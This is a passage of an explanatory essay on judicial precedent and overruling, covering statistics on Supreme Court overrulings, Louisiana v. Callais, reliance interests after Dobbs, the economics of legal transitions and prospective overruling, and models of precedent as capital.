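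The second condition makes the proposal controversial. The Washington court thought its new reason was the best reading of the statute, so it would have reached the same result without any precedent. Boeglin would also let a court keep a result when the new reason is plausible but not the one the court would choose if it were deciding the question for the first time. In the lobby case, a court that had abandoned the doorstep rule might still rule for the shop because the tenant's lease named the lobby as the place for deliveries, even if it found that argument only fairly good. This resembles Nelson's view that courts should follow an earlier reading if the text permits it.

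Boeglin argues that the practice serves the same purposes as stare decisis and makes clear whether and why a weakened precedent is still law. He acknowledges the danger that courts will adopt second-best law to save old results, which the third condition is supposed to limit. But that condition requires a kind of weighing that judges already disagree about, and the Roberts Court has said it takes a "dim view" of the practice. The test would be most useful for the many decisions that no one has a strong reason to reopen.

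### How often the Court overrules

In April 2026 Pew Research Center published a count of Supreme Court overrulings since the Court's founding, using data from the Library of Congress and the Supreme Court Database at Pennsylvania State University. The Library counts a decision as overturned if a majority of the justices said so or used language that was "functionally equivalent". By the end of the 2024 term, 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings, or 0.8%, had overturned an earlier decision. In the 2005 to 2024 terms, 21 of 1,471 rulings did so, or 1.4%, down from 2.0% in the previous 20 terms and 2.1% in the 20 before those. Boeglin writes in *Old Rulings, New Reasons* that "we live in an age of overruling", but that it is not the first and may not be the worst.

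These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of all the Court's rulings, and in most of those cases nobody had asked the Court to overrule anything. According to Fritze's 2026 CNN report, *The Supreme Court keeps overturning precedent. It swears that it’s not*, the political scientist Lee Epstein studied 558 cases from 2005 to 2013 in which lawyers had attacked an earlier decision. The Court explicitly overruled a precedent in 4% of them and departed from one in about 28%.

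*The Hazards of Precedent*, a statistical study of how long judicial opinions last, puts the long-run chance that the Court will overrule a given precedent at roughly 1%. The chance is much higher for some kinds of precedent and in some periods. The study identified 721 opinions that were no longer good law. Courts had overturned 413 of these, and the rest had lost their force in other ways.

Pew Research Center also looked at how long overturned decisions had lasted. Its table covers 292 decisions, more than the number of overturning rulings, because one ruling can overturn several precedents. *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which required unanimous verdicts to convict in criminal jury trials, overturned two. The decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and those overturned in the most recent 20 terms had stood for about 38. About 57% were overturned within 25 years, while ten lasted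 a century or more.

A precedent does not necessarily become much safer after 25 years, because most overruled precedents can be young even when age has no effect on the risk. Suppose a court issues 100 precedents a year for 50 years, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being overruled in any year, whatever its age. By the end, about 120 will have been overruled, roughly three-quarters of them within 25 years of being issued. Every precedent starts out young, but only those from the court's early years have had time to grow old, so most of the precedents at risk at any time are fairly young. For similar reasons, the recent average of 38 years does not show that the Court has become more willing to overrule old precedents, since it now has more of them to overrule.

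### What puts a precedent at risk

To estimate the risk that a standing precedent will be overruled, researchers have to study the precedents that survived as well as those that were overruled. Most early studies examined only overruled cases, so they could not show which features set those cases apart. In *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, Spriggs and Hansford (2001) tracked 5,971 cases that the Court decided in its 1946 to 1995 terms, of which it had overruled 97 by the end of that period. They followed each precedent year by year with a duration model, which estimates the chance that something that has lasted so far will end in the next interval.

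For an average case from the 1940s, the chance that the Court would overrule it in its 25th year was 0.0356%, or about 1 in 2,800. The risk hardly changed with age, falling very slightly as a precedent grew older. Other features made much more difference:

| Feature of the precedent | Change in yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Each time the Court has distinguished, limited, questioned or criticized it | +57.4% |
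| Decided by a one-vote margin | +53.6% |
| Each concurring opinion published with it | +22.4% |
| Each point of ideological distance from the current Court | +4.4% |
| Decided unanimously | −46.9% |
| Based on a statute, compared with the Constitution | −48.2% |
| Each time the Court has followed it | No statistically significant change |

The result for statutes suggests that Brandeis's distinction affects what the Court does as well as what it says. But Spriggs and Hansford found no sign that the Court considered whether the current Congress and President agreed with a precedent.

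Spriggs and Hansford measured ideological distance by how often justices voted for liberal outcomes, comparing the middle justice of the old majority with the middle justice of the current Court. One point of distance matters little, but the effects multiply. They illustrate this with three imaginary precedents. The average one has a 97.1% chance of surviving 50 years. A constitutional precedent decided by one vote has a 77.9% chance if the Court moves steadily away from it, to the greatest distance in the data. If the Court instead treats it negatively once every five years, its chance is 19.6%. This last case is extreme, since few real precedents are treated negatively that often.

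The study also provides little evidence about very old precedents. It left out cases decided before 1946, so it would not have included *Humphrey's Executor*, which was overruled after 91 years. The longest-lived of its 97 overruled cases had stood for 40 years.

### Whether courts throw good money after bad

Gely (1998), in *Of Sinking and Escalating*, suggests that escalation of commitment may help explain why courts keep following wrong precedents. Psychologists use this term for people's tendency to spend more on a failing project in the hope of recovering what they have lost. Gely's main example is a chief executive whose nuclear power plant was supposed to cost about $70 million and has cost over $2.5 billion after seven years. The money already spent is a sunk cost, gone whether or not he finishes the plant, so it should not affect his decision.

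Gely argues that courts are in a similar position. They make a decision, learn from legislatures and other courts how it turned out, and then have to choose whether to keep following it without being certain. He would weaken stare decisis but not abolish it, because judges, unlike a car owner, also have to maintain the legitimacy of the legal process. He sees no good reason to protect statutory precedents more than constitutional ones.

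The comparison leaves out a difference between sunk costs and reliance costs. The executive can't get his money back by finishing the plant, but the court can still protect shops that priced their goods on the assumption that buyers bear the loss, because they will suffer only if it changes the rule. A judge makes the executive's mistake if she keeps a wrong rule because the court has already put so much work into defending it, but not if she keeps it to protect those shops.

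If courts did escalate in this way, a precedent should become less likely to be overruled each time the Court followed it. Spriggs and Hansford's data show no clear sign of this, which counts against the theory. But the test is indirect. The Court may follow a precedent often because its subject produces many lawsuits, which also bring more chances to overrule it, and this could hide a protective effect. Individual judges can resist escalating, as Lord Bridge did in *Shivpuri* when he wrote against his own decision from a year earlier. The history of *Chevron* fits the theory at first. For decades the Court kept repairing the test instead of asking whether to keep it, but then it stopped using the test and finally overruled *Chevron*.

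### Precedents emptied without being overruled

The strongest effect in the study, that of negative treatment, has two possible explanations. Spriggs and Hansford see it as evidence of a legal norm under which justices are freer to overrule a precedent the Court has already weakened. They conclude that such norms influence overruling more than the justices' policy preferences do. But justices who want to overrule a precedent can weaken it first, as Kagan accused the majority of doing in *Loper Bright*. By her account, justices stop applying a decision where it should apply, criticize it in a few opinions, wait some years, and then cite the neglect and the criticism as reasons to overrule it, a technique she called "overruling-through-enfeeblement". If she is right, the negative treatments are early steps toward a decision the justices already favor, and the statistics are weaker evidence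 of legal norms than they seem.

Sometimes the Court takes all the early steps toward overruling a precedent but never overrules it. Feldman puts *Lemon*, the religious-funding case, in this group, but *Old Rulings, New Reasons* lists *Kennedy v. Bremerton* (2022), a case about prayer at a public school, among recent rulings that discarded a precedent, which in that case was *Lemon*. Anyone counting overrulings has to decide whether the Court's language came close enough to one. Lower courts have a harder problem, because even a weakened precedent still binds them. Feldman told the US public radio network NPR, in the interview that Connecticut Public carried, that gradual erosion gives appeals judges a good deal of discretion, because they can look for ways around the limits the Supreme Court has put on a precedent or narrow it further themselves.

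The most contested recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais*. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting practices that give members of a racial group less opportunity than others to elect the candidates they prefer. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's 2022 map of congressional districts probably violated Section 2 because it lacked a second district with a black majority. The state drew a new map with that second district, and other voters challenged it as racial discrimination. On April 29, 2026, the Court agreed with them, six to three, and held that Section 2, properly read, had never required the second district.

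To reach that result, Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion "updated" the test that courts had used since *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986). Under that test, voters had to show that a minority group was large and compact enough to form a district, that its members tended to vote together, and that the majority usually voted as a bloc against them. Voters must now also show that party loyalty does not explain these voting patterns. Any alternative map they propose must ignore race and meet all the state's legitimate goals, including its political ones. The evidence as a whole must support a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

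Three years earlier, in *Allen v. Milligan*, the Court had ruled for black voters in Alabama and declined to rework nearly forty years of law on Section 2. Alito wrote in *Callais* that "we have not overruled *Allen*". He read *Allen* as rejecting only Alabama's proposal that courts compare its map with a large set of maps drawn by computer without regard to race. Alabama had not defended its map on political grounds, so the Court had not needed to decide whether voters must separate race from party. Kagan replied in dissent that the supposed updates "eviscerate the law". She imagined a state splitting a 90% black district among six majority-white ones. She wrote that this had been the classic violation of Section 2, but that under the new test the voters would almost certainly lose, because the state could say it was trying to help one party.

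Alito's argument successfully distinguishes *Allen*, because a decision does not settle a question that nobody raised, and the ruling on Alabama's computer maps still stands. But *Allen* had also applied the *Gingles* test as it then was, and voters who bring the same kind of evidence today can lose because they did not account for party. For them the law has changed about as much as if the Court had overruled the old test. Richard Pildes, an election-law scholar quoted by Fritze, said there was "no question" that the Court had completely rewritten the framework. Accused of disrespecting precedent, Alito fairly replied that Kagan's dissent attacked several of the Court's recent decisions, but that does not answer Pildes.

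*Callais* came too late for Pew's count, which would probably omit a similar case anyway because the *Callais* majority expressly denied overruling anything. In 2025 Roberts defended his Court by pointing out that it had averaged fewer than two overrulings a year. Fritze confirms the figure but notes that it leaves out precedents the Court has stripped of most of their force without formally overruling them. In *Confining Cases to Their Facts*, Rice and Boeglin (2018) studied the most extreme form of this practice, in which a court declares that a precedent applies only to facts like those of the original case. They found that courts used this technique and overruling interchangeably, with little attention to the differences.

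Feldman sees some benefit in the practice, since frequent open overrulings would leave lower courts and the public unsure what law to follow. But a court that denies it is overruling a precedent also avoids having to show a special justification for doing so. Steve Vladeck, a law professor quoted by Fritze, says it is harder to persuade Congress to respond when only lawyers understand what is left of a decision. After the Court read Section 2 to require proof of intent, Congress responded in 1982 by amending the statute so that discriminatory results were enough. A similar amendment might not succeed again, because Alito also wrote that a ban on unequal results alone would exceed Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment.

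## Reliance: who loses when a rule changes

Whether a court overrules a precedent openly or narrows it until little remains, the people who acted on it lose. Someone relies on a rule when she does something because of it that she cannot undo without loss. Expecting the rule to last is not enough. A shop owner who dropped her parcel insurance because of the doorstep rule has lost by relying on it when the rule is overturned. A competitor who would have charged the same prices and hired the same courier under any rule has not, though he may owe refunds.

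### What people build on a rule

Eskridge (2023), in *Reliance Interests in Statutory and Constitutional Interpretation*, calls reliance interests the "dark matter" of American legal interpretation. He finds that reliance extends well beyond business. Society adapts to legal entitlements, and legislators, administrators and judges assume in their work that settled law will hold.

Reliance is easiest to see in contracts and property, where a court can read the documents and see the prices. Some of it is invisible even there, because many rules of contract law are default rules, which apply only if the parties have not agreed on something else. Louis Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that parties who disliked an old default rule may have paid to write around it, but nobody will have paid to write around a new rule before it existed. He thinks it may be better to keep a slightly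 inefficient default rule, because people are used to it and draft their contracts accordingly.

People also rely on law when they choose a career, a partner or a place to live, and they seldom record why. Kaplow gives the example of going to medical school, whose value depends on future law about taxes, malpractice, health insurance and the immigration of doctors. A graduate can't get back the years she spent training if those laws change to her disadvantage.

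Legislatures build on precedent too, as Congress did when it modeled many agencies on the one in *Humphrey's Executor*. Such reliance is harder to establish when the precedent lets officials change course. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice Roberts argued that *Chevron* had produced no meaningful reliance because it let an agency change its reading of a statute as often as it liked. His argument is fair for companies trying to guess the next regulation but weaker for Congress, which had spent forty years writing statutes that left gaps for agencies to fill.

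Finally, lawyers, police officers and compliance staff lose some of the value of what they have learned. *The Costs of Legal Change* argues that a new law, whatever its content, can cause substantial friction in a legal system. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, treats training as an investment. An airline that teaches its mechanics one way to overhaul an engine benefits each time they use it, but has to pay to retrain them if the law requires another way. In *Gant*, the car-search case, Justice Alito objected in dissent that police had scrupulously relied on the old rule in many searches. These losses are real, but most people have to retrain only once.

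### *Casey* and *Dobbs*

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court considered whether to overrule *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which had recognized a constitutional right to abortion. It had to decide whether to count reliance that nobody could prove with a deed or a contract. The three justices who wrote the controlling opinion conceded that reliance of the commercial kind was slight, since people could respond to a ban almost at once by changing how they avoided pregnancy. But they also considered that for two decades people had organized their relationships, and women had planned their working lives, knowing that abortion was available if contraception failed. The justices admitted that they could not measure this reliance exactly, but they counted it as a reason to keep *Roe*'s central holding.

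In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). Justice Alito's majority opinion accepted *Casey*'s concession that conventional reliance was not at stake, and rejected the broader kind of reliance that *Casey* had recognized. Reliance had to be "very concrete", like that of people who have bought property or signed contracts. Alito wrote that courts were badly placed to judge how the right to abortion had affected society and women's lives, which was an empirical question, and that women who wanted to keep the right could seek it through the political process.

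Varsava (2023), in *Precedent, Reliance, and Dobbs*, argues that the *Dobbs* majority was wrong even by its own test, because people had concrete interests in the right to abortion as well as intangible ones. She also rejects the test. In her account, stable law matters because it respects people's autonomy and dignity by letting them foresee their rights and plan their lives, not because stability is valuable in itself. If courts protect reliance for that reason, it is hard to see why they should protect plans to build a factory but not plans for a family.

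Rochelle Hestnas proposes that courts recognize psychological reliance, and reliance by people who do not hold the right themselves (Legal Theory Blog, *Hestnas on Reliance in Stare Decisis Doctrine*, 2026). She also wants judges to state openly how much they value the conduct people had planned, because otherwise a judge who disapproves of that conduct can hide a moral judgment behind a finding that there was no reliance.

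The best defense of *Dobbs* is that judges cannot reliably weigh diffuse reliance. Every important constitutional decision affects how people see themselves and their society, so a court that counts diffuse reliance will find it everywhere, including behind the precedents that most need overruling, such as the one that allowed segregation. A judge can roughly compare the cost of rewriting contracts in two cases, but she has no scale for comparing changes in how people see themselves and may well find whatever she hopes to find. Brian Roberts's *In Search of Lost Reliance* (2026) criticizes the Court's recent practice and accuses it of adjusting its treatment of reliance to reach the results it favors. His remedy still has something in common with the *Dobbs* approach, since he would exclude some kinds of reliance altogether and adopt more objective standards.

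This defense gives judges good reason to be cautious about diffuse reliance, but not to ignore it. A judge who can't measure a loss still has to decide the case, and ignoring the loss amounts to estimating it at zero. Some of the adjustment after *Dobbs* was concrete. Many clinics provided more abortions, largely because patients were arriving from other states, and some started mailing pills to patients elsewhere. The segregation example raises a problem other than measurement. White Southerners plainly did rely on the old rule, but their reliance deserved little weight because of what they were using the rule to do. The *Dobbs* majority could have argued that people had relied on *Roe* but that the state's interest in fetal life outweighed their reliance. Hestnas's approach would have required the majority to state that judgment openly.

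### Why protect people who could have hedged?

Even concrete reliance may not deserve protection. Kozel (2013), in *Precedent and Reliance*, points out that the Court has repeatedly warned that it may overrule any precedent, and that it noted in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) that it had overruled 33 constitutional decisions, wholly or partly, in the previous 20 terms. Kozel compares the Court to someone who tells an acquaintance what she intends to do, adds that she may change her mind, and describes the many times she has done so before. If she does change her mind, the acquaintance needs no compensation if he took precautions, and was either careless or gambling if he didn't. A company that treats a precedent as permanent is much like an acquaintance who takes no precautions.

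Kaplow adds that arguments from expectation are circular. People can reasonably expect courts to protect reliance if courts usually do, but not if they never do. Either practice would seem to justify itself, so a court can't use people's expectations to decide which to adopt.

Varsava replies that American courts have followed and praised stare decisis, so they have led people to rely on precedent and would surprise them unfairly by abandoning it. That is a strong objection to a court that suddenly disregards reliance, but it doesn't establish how much weight the court should have given reliance in the first place. Some overrulings also surprise nobody. Someone who builds a business on a recent five-to-four decision that several justices have promised to overturn has had plenty of notice.

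### A plant built on a doubtful rule

Since expectations can't settle the question, economists look at how protection changes what people do beforehand. Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) argued that uncertainty about government action is in many ways like any other uncertainty, and that markets seem to handle it more efficiently than government relief does. His 2003 paper uses floods to explain why. People build less on a flood plain if they have to pay for the damage themselves. If the government promises to cover their losses, they keep the profits from dry years while taxpayers pay for flood damage, so they build too much. Similarly, a firm makes less of a possibly dangerous product if it could be banned without compensation, and the likelier the danger, the less it makes.

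The figures in this illustration are invented. A firm can build a plant for 100. The plant will be worth 150 if a precedent stands and 40 if the court overrules it. Assume that the court would overrule only if the rule proved mistaken, and that 40 would then be the plant's real worth to society, after subtracting the harm it does. If *p* is the chance of overruling, the plant's expected value is

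150(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 150 − 110*p*.

Building pays if the expected value is more than 100, so *p* must be below 50/110, or about 45%. At 60% the expected value is 84, so a firm that bears its own risk won't build, and society is better off.

Now suppose the court always protects firms that have invested, by keeping the rule even if it proves mistaken. The firm expects 150 whatever happens, so it builds, and society spends 100 on a plant worth 84 on average. Partial protection can cause the same waste. If the firm could count on recovering a quarter of the 110 it stands to lose, the plant would be worth 100.5 to it on average, and it would still build.

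Protection also discourages hedging. Suppose the firm could instead pay 110 for a plant that is easy to convert. This plant would be worth 150 if the rule stands and 90 if it falls. At a 30% chance of overruling, the convertible plant has an expected profit of 22 and the ordinary plant 17, so an unprotected firm would choose the convertible one. A fully protected firm would choose the ordinary plant and save 10, because protection already covers its loss if the rule falls.

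### When protection is still justified

Kaplow later complained that readers had sometimes taken his 1986 article as an argument for particular policies, and blamed this partly on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". His result depends above all on the assumption that the new law is better than the old. If the overruling is itself a mistake, the plant is still worth 150 to society, and a firm that doesn't build it for fear of the court gives up a gain of 50. Kaplow makes a similar point about banning a product that is actually beneficial. The case for leaving people unprotected is therefore strongest when a court overrules because of new evidence, and weaker when the court has merely gained a new majority, since there is then less reason to think the new rule is an improvement.

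Protection is also easier to justify for people who had no real choice. The Constitution gives Congress the power to "coin Money", and some lawyers who follow its original meaning think the Court was wrong in the 1870s to let Congress issue paper money. Kozel notes that a citizen can hardly guard against that error by refusing banknotes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *When Should the Supreme Court Follow its Own Mistaken Precedents?* argues that even justices who agreed about the error would be very unlikely to correct it, because the economic effects could be catastrophic. The post concedes that nobody has a coherent theory of how much reliance is enough. Kozel thinks the argument from lack of choice applies only in some cases. A company that arranges its business to exploit a tax ruling has made a calculated decision, and protecting it leaves everyone else with the bad ruling.

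According to Kozel, Masur and Nash's *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* (2010) found no meaningful American market for insurance against regulatory change and attributed this mainly to the difficulty of pricing such insurance. Large companies hardly need it, because their shareholders usually own other stocks. A family whose home or pension depends on one ruling hasn't spread its risk in this way and is probably worse at judging that risk. Kozel answers that people can at least rely less on precedents that look shaky. That advice is more useful to a political group planning its fundraising than to a couple deciding when to have children.

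Kozel's own solution is for courts to consider the disruption that overruling would cause, whether or not the people affected should have seen it coming. Courts would then avoid the awkward question of who deserves protection, and they could consider people whom the precedent never directly governed. But Kaplow's problem remains. If firms learn that courts won't overrule a precedent when doing so would be disruptive, they will build even at a 60% risk, because building creates the disruption. Kaplow warns that if a government promises no relief but keeps granting it, people will ignore the promise. A court could discount losses that people incurred after the risk had become obvious, but then it would again have to decide whose reliance was reasonable.

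The incentive argument is weaker against firms that did only what the law required. Shavell imagines a factory that installed the required smoke scrubber five years ago. Engineers have since developed a better and cheaper one. To add invented numbers to his example, suppose the new scrubber costs 50 and prevents 100 of harm, while the old one prevents 80. A new factory should install the new scrubber, for a net gain of 50. The old factory would spend 50 to prevent another 20 of harm, so it should keep its current scrubber. Its owner did not overinvest in the hope of protection, because regulators had specified the equipment.

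Shavell concludes that Kaplow's criticism of exemptions holds when the law makes people pay for all the harm they cause, as under strict liability. Firms then already have a reason to compare the cost of new equipment with the harm it prevents, and an exemption would weaken that reason. If the law instead sets a standard, forcing everyone to meet a new one may waste equipment that still works. But Shavell rejects a more familiar argument for stable law, that the risk of stricter standards will deter people from useful activities. Firms that comply with a standard don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they already tend to do too much of the activity.

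### Correcting the error at a lower cost

Shavell's scrubber example suggests that lawmakers can correct an error and avoid most of the reliance cost by applying the new rule only to new factories. Lawyers call this grandfathering, and it is common in zoning. If a town decides that houses must stand at least 50 feet from the road, a house already standing at 30 feet can usually stay. Moving it would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the benefit would be mostly aesthetic. Towns often don't exempt existing houses from rules on sewer connections or safety fences, which cost owners less and protect people's health.

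An exemption can outlast the reason for it. Under the Clean Air Act, old power plants can keep their exemptions indefinitely, as long as they avoid certain major modifications. Shavell thinks this is probably a mistake, since old plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve. Kaplow adds that exempt firms can even profit from a new rule if it keeps competitors out. There is no reason to exempt conduct that people can change at little cost, such as how often they inspect a tank for leaks.

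Courts have less freedom than legislatures to write exemptions with dates and thresholds. If exemptions are impractical, Shavell would often keep the old rule until the new rule's benefits for newcomers exceed the waste of imposing it on everyone else.

A court can, however, use prospective overruling, which changes the rule for future conduct only. The classic American case is *Great Northern Railway v. Sunburst Oil & Refining* (1932). Montana's highest court had held that shippers could recover freight charges that regulators had approved but later found excessive. When Sunburst sued for such a refund, the court said that its earlier ruling was wrong and that it would not follow that ruling in future. It still made the railroad pay, because the old ruling had been the law when Sunburst shipped its oil. The railroad claimed that this violated the U.S. Constitution. Justice Benjamin Cardozo,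 writing for the Supreme Court, replied that the Constitution "has no voice upon the subject" and left the choice to each state.

The Supreme Court also limited some of its own rulings to future events, but later retreated from the practice. In 1989 it held that a state could not tax federal pensions while exempting those of its own retirees. Virginia, which had taxed pensions this way, refused to refund what it had collected in earlier years. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, all courts must also apply that rule to past events in every case still open on direct review. The Court could still formally decline to apply a new rule even to the parties before it, but it has made clear that it dislikes prospective overruling. States can still overrule prospectively on questions of state law.

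British judges have also been wary of changing the law only for the future. *Spectrum Plus* (2005) concerned a standard form of security that banks had taken over debts owed to their customers since a trial judge approved it in 1979. If the judge was wrong, tax authorities and some other creditors would be paid before the bank when a customer went bust. The bank asked the House of Lords to make any change in the law apply only to the future. The House overruled the 1979 decision and refused the request, though several judges said they might grant such a request in an exceptional case.

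Prospective overruling also protects people less than it may seem to. Kaplow describes an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. If the law changes after one year and the new rule applies only from then on, it still affects the returns from the other twenty-nine. Prospective overruling does much more for someone facing claims over past business, such as a shop that could be held liable for parcels stolen over the past year.

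It also suits some errors better than others. Kaplow distinguishes a product that was always harmful, though regulators didn't know it, from one that becomes harmful only because it interferes with a new technology. Making producers pay for past harm in the first case gives others a reason to look for dangers early. In the second case the earlier sales did no harm, so the new rule need only apply to future sales. By the same reasoning, a court has a better case for exempting past conduct from a new rule when circumstances have changed than when the precedent was wrong from the start.

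The main objection to prospective overruling is that the litigant who exposes the error gains nothing. The railroad in *Sunburst* was right about Montana law and still had to pay. If every successful challenge ended that way, fewer people would pay lawyers to bring one, and wrong precedents would last longer.

The Illinois Supreme Court tried to avoid this in *Molitor v. Kaneland* (1959), when it abolished school districts' immunity from injury claims. It applied the new rule to future accidents and to Thomas Molitor, the boy in the case, who had been hurt in a school bus accident. But a child hurt elsewhere on the same day could get nothing, only because Molitor's case had reached the court first. *Harper* rules out that compromise on questions of federal law. The objection is also weaker when the challenger will face the same rule again. A railroad that loses one refund can expect to benefit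 from the corrected rule on later shipments, but an injured child usually has only one claim.

Courts can also reduce reliance by signaling doubt before they overrule. Suppose the firm in the plant example thinks the risk of overruling is 20%, and a judge's remarks persuade it that the real figure is 60%. If it hears them before it builds, it avoids an expected loss of 16, but if the plant is already standing, the warning comes too late to save the money. A court that criticizes many precedents and overrules few will also scare people away from sound investments. And judges are often reluctant to give the most useful warnings. A new justice's arrival can suddenly change a precedent's chances of survival, but, as Kozel observes, the Court would find it uncomfortable to declare that everyone should have expected certain decisions to fall once a colleague was confirmed.

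Retailers had three years' warning before the Supreme Court overruled its sales-tax precedents in *Wayfair*, and South Dakota's law protected them from back taxes. Justice Kennedy wrote in 2015 that the Court should reconsider its physical-presence rule. South Dakota passed the law the next year to create a test case, and included a ban on applying the tax retroactively. When the Court overruled its precedents in 2018, the state could collect tax on future sales.

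## What predictable courts are worth

Someone planning to open an online shop in 2017 had not yet relied on the old sales-tax rule, so she had nothing to lose if the Court overruled it. Justice Kennedy's warning that it might was still useful to her, because she could budget for collecting the tax in more states. Predictability matters even to people who have not yet acted on a rule, and they can lack it for years even when no rule changes.

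Suppose no court has decided who bears the loss when a thief takes a parcel from a doorstep. If the shop and the buyer are both cautious, each pays to insure the same parcel. If each assumes the loss falls on the other, nobody insures it. Once a court has decided the question and both expect later courts to follow the decision, only the one who bears the loss needs insurance. Much of this benefit is the same whichever side the court chooses, which helps explain why Justice Brandeis thought it was usually more important to settle a rule than to settle it right.

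The American jurist James Kent wrote that stable, well-known rules let lawyers give safe advice and let other people "venture with confidence to buy and trust" (quoted in Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, *Why Stare Decisis?*, 2013). Economists have since tried to work out how much this confidence is worth and whether judges have reason to provide it.

### When disputes settle

Predictable law saves some of the cost of trials. In another invented case, a hotel orders $100,000 worth of lamps, the courier leaves the crates at the loading dock, and thieves take them. The hotel sues the seller for the full price. A trial would cost each side $15,000, which neither could recover from the other. The hotel's lawyers put the hotel's chance of winning at 65%, and the seller's lawyers put the hotel's chance at 55%.

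If they go to trial, the hotel expects to end up with $50,000, which is 65% of $100,000 less its costs. The seller expects to lose $70,000, which is 55% of $100,000 plus its costs. Any payment between $50,000 and $70,000 would leave both of them better off than a trial, so they have good reason to settle. But if the hotel's lawyers put its chance of winning at 80% and the seller's lawyers put it at 40%, the hotel won't accept less than $65,000 and the seller won't pay more than $55,000, so they go to trial.

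More generally, the two sides go to trial when

(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *C*,

where *p* is the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning, *q* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *D* is the amount at stake and *C* is the two sides' joint trial costs. In the hotel's case the estimates have to differ by more than 30 percentage points.

Under this condition, the two sides go to trial because they disagree about the odds, not just because the outcome is uncertain. If both think the hotel has an even chance of winning, they can settle for about $50,000, but unclear law gives them more room to disagree.

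A precedent that plainly covers the case brings the two estimates together only if both sides expect the court to follow it. Suppose the doorstep rule plainly covers loading docks, so the hotel can win only if the court overrules it. If the hotel puts the chance of that at 50% and the seller puts it at 10%, they will go to trial even though they agree on the current law. In *Overruling and the instability of law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) use the same condition to model such appeals. In their model, both sides know the precedent and the judge's leanings but disagree about which of them will have the stronger argument, and they appeal only when the judge might be willing to overrule.

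The condition fits disputes about a single sum of money better than test cases. South Dakota passed its sales-tax law to get a precedent overruled, so a settlement would have defeated the purpose. A seller that ships thousands of parcels may also spend more on one case than the case is worth, because it will face the same rule again.

Settling also has a drawback for people outside the dispute. Landes and Posner (1976) point out in *Legal Precedent* that others learn little about the content of the law from a settlement, even when the parties publish its terms. If the hotel and the seller settle, the next hotel and seller will know no more about the law on loading docks than the first pair did. Some disputes have to go to court before the law is clear enough for others to settle.

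### Precedents as capital

Landes and Posner treat a legal system's accumulated precedents as a stock of capital. The stock provides information year after year about which conduct the law penalizes and how heavily, much as a factory's machines keep producing goods. That information loses value as circumstances change, though a precedent doesn't wear out as a machine does. A ruling on a collision between two horse-drawn wagons became less useful once people drove cars. New statutes and new judges can also make old rulings less informative.

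If *L* is the size of the stock, *I* is the amount that courts add in a year and *d* is the share of its value that the stock loses in a year, then

*L* (this year) = *I* (last year) + (1 − *d*) × *L* (last year).

Producing precedents takes up the time of judges, lawyers, jurors and witnesses, so a legal system can have too many of them. In the model, courts should keep adding precedents until the yearly value of one more equals its cost multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that a precedent costs $200,000 to produce and the interest rate is 5%. If the precedent loses 5% of its value each year, it is worth producing if it provides at least $20,000 worth of information a year. If it loses 15% a year, it has to provide at least $40,000 worth. The threshold is easier to meet in areas of law that affect many people, because they can all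 use the same precedent.

Frequent overruling has much the same effect as faster depreciation of precedents. Lawyers learn less from a decision they expect the court to abandon in a few years, so the effort of producing it does less good. An overruling also creates a new precedent, but that precedent is of little use to people who doubt it will last.

To study how precedents lose value, Landes and Posner collected the citations in 658 federal appeals court decisions from 1974 and 1975, about a tenth of the total. They also used a smaller sample from 1960 and the Supreme Court's decisions from its 1974 term. In the main sample, the cited Supreme Court decisions had an average age of 19.1 years and a median age, which Landes and Posner call the half-life, of 9.8 years. Cited decisions from other courts had an average age of 9.9 years and a half-life of 4.3 years. The Supreme Court cited somewhat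 older cases, with half-lives of 13 years for its own decisions and 5.4 years for those of other courts.

The age of citations also varied with the subject. The Supreme Court decisions that appeals judges cited were 33.8 years old on average in common law cases, such as disputes over accidents and contracts, and 10.1 years old in civil rights cases. Judges' personal habits seem to account for little of the variation in age. Landes and Posner reasoned that a judge who enjoys citing cases would probably cite older ones, but the number of citations in an opinion explained at most 7% of the variation in their average age.

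These ages are not depreciation rates, because citations can become younger even if old cases keep their value. When courts publish more decisions each year, recent cases make up more of what a judge can cite. The civil rights figure probably has another cause as well. Congress passed the main modern civil rights statute only in 1964, so judges in 1974 had few older decisions about it to cite. To estimate depreciation, a researcher also needs the number of precedents that courts produced in each earlier year.

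Landes and Posner expect general precedents to last longer than specific ones. A broad principle about liability for accidents can survive changes that make a ruling on flagmen at railroad crossings useless. They think this partly explains why judges cite older decisions from the Supreme Court than from other courts, since the Supreme Court can hear few cases and tends to choose those with wide application.

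### Why a court might tie its own hands

The public benefits if courts are predictable, but the judge in a particular case may see a good reason to make an exception. Courts usually rule after people have acted, when the incentives that justified a strict rule can no longer change what those people did. For example, strong patents give companies a reason to pay for research into new drugs. Once a company has invented a drug, the research money has already been spent, and a ruling for a competitor who copied the drug would lower prices. Similarly, lenders lend more if they know that courts will enforce their rights, but when a borrower is in trouble, making the lenders accept new terms may be less wasteful than closing the business.

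Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem because the decision that is best to promise in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out. If every court gives in, companies expect leniency and do less research, and lenders lend less. An AI developer that has already paid to train a system faces a similar temptation to loosen its release standard, though Anderlini and colleagues do not make that comparison.

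They model a long series of courts, each of which decides one case and cares about later cases as well as its own. A court can give a tough ruling, which is better if one judges it before people act, or a lenient ruling, which is better afterwards. The model works as follows:

1. Precedent covers some share of all possible cases, which can be called its reach. Chance determines whether the next case falls within it.
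2. If precedent covers the case, the court has to give the tough ruling, and the reach stays the same.
3. If precedent does not cover the case, the court is free to choose. A lenient ruling leaves the reach as it was, but a tough ruling extends it, so that later courts have to be tough more often.
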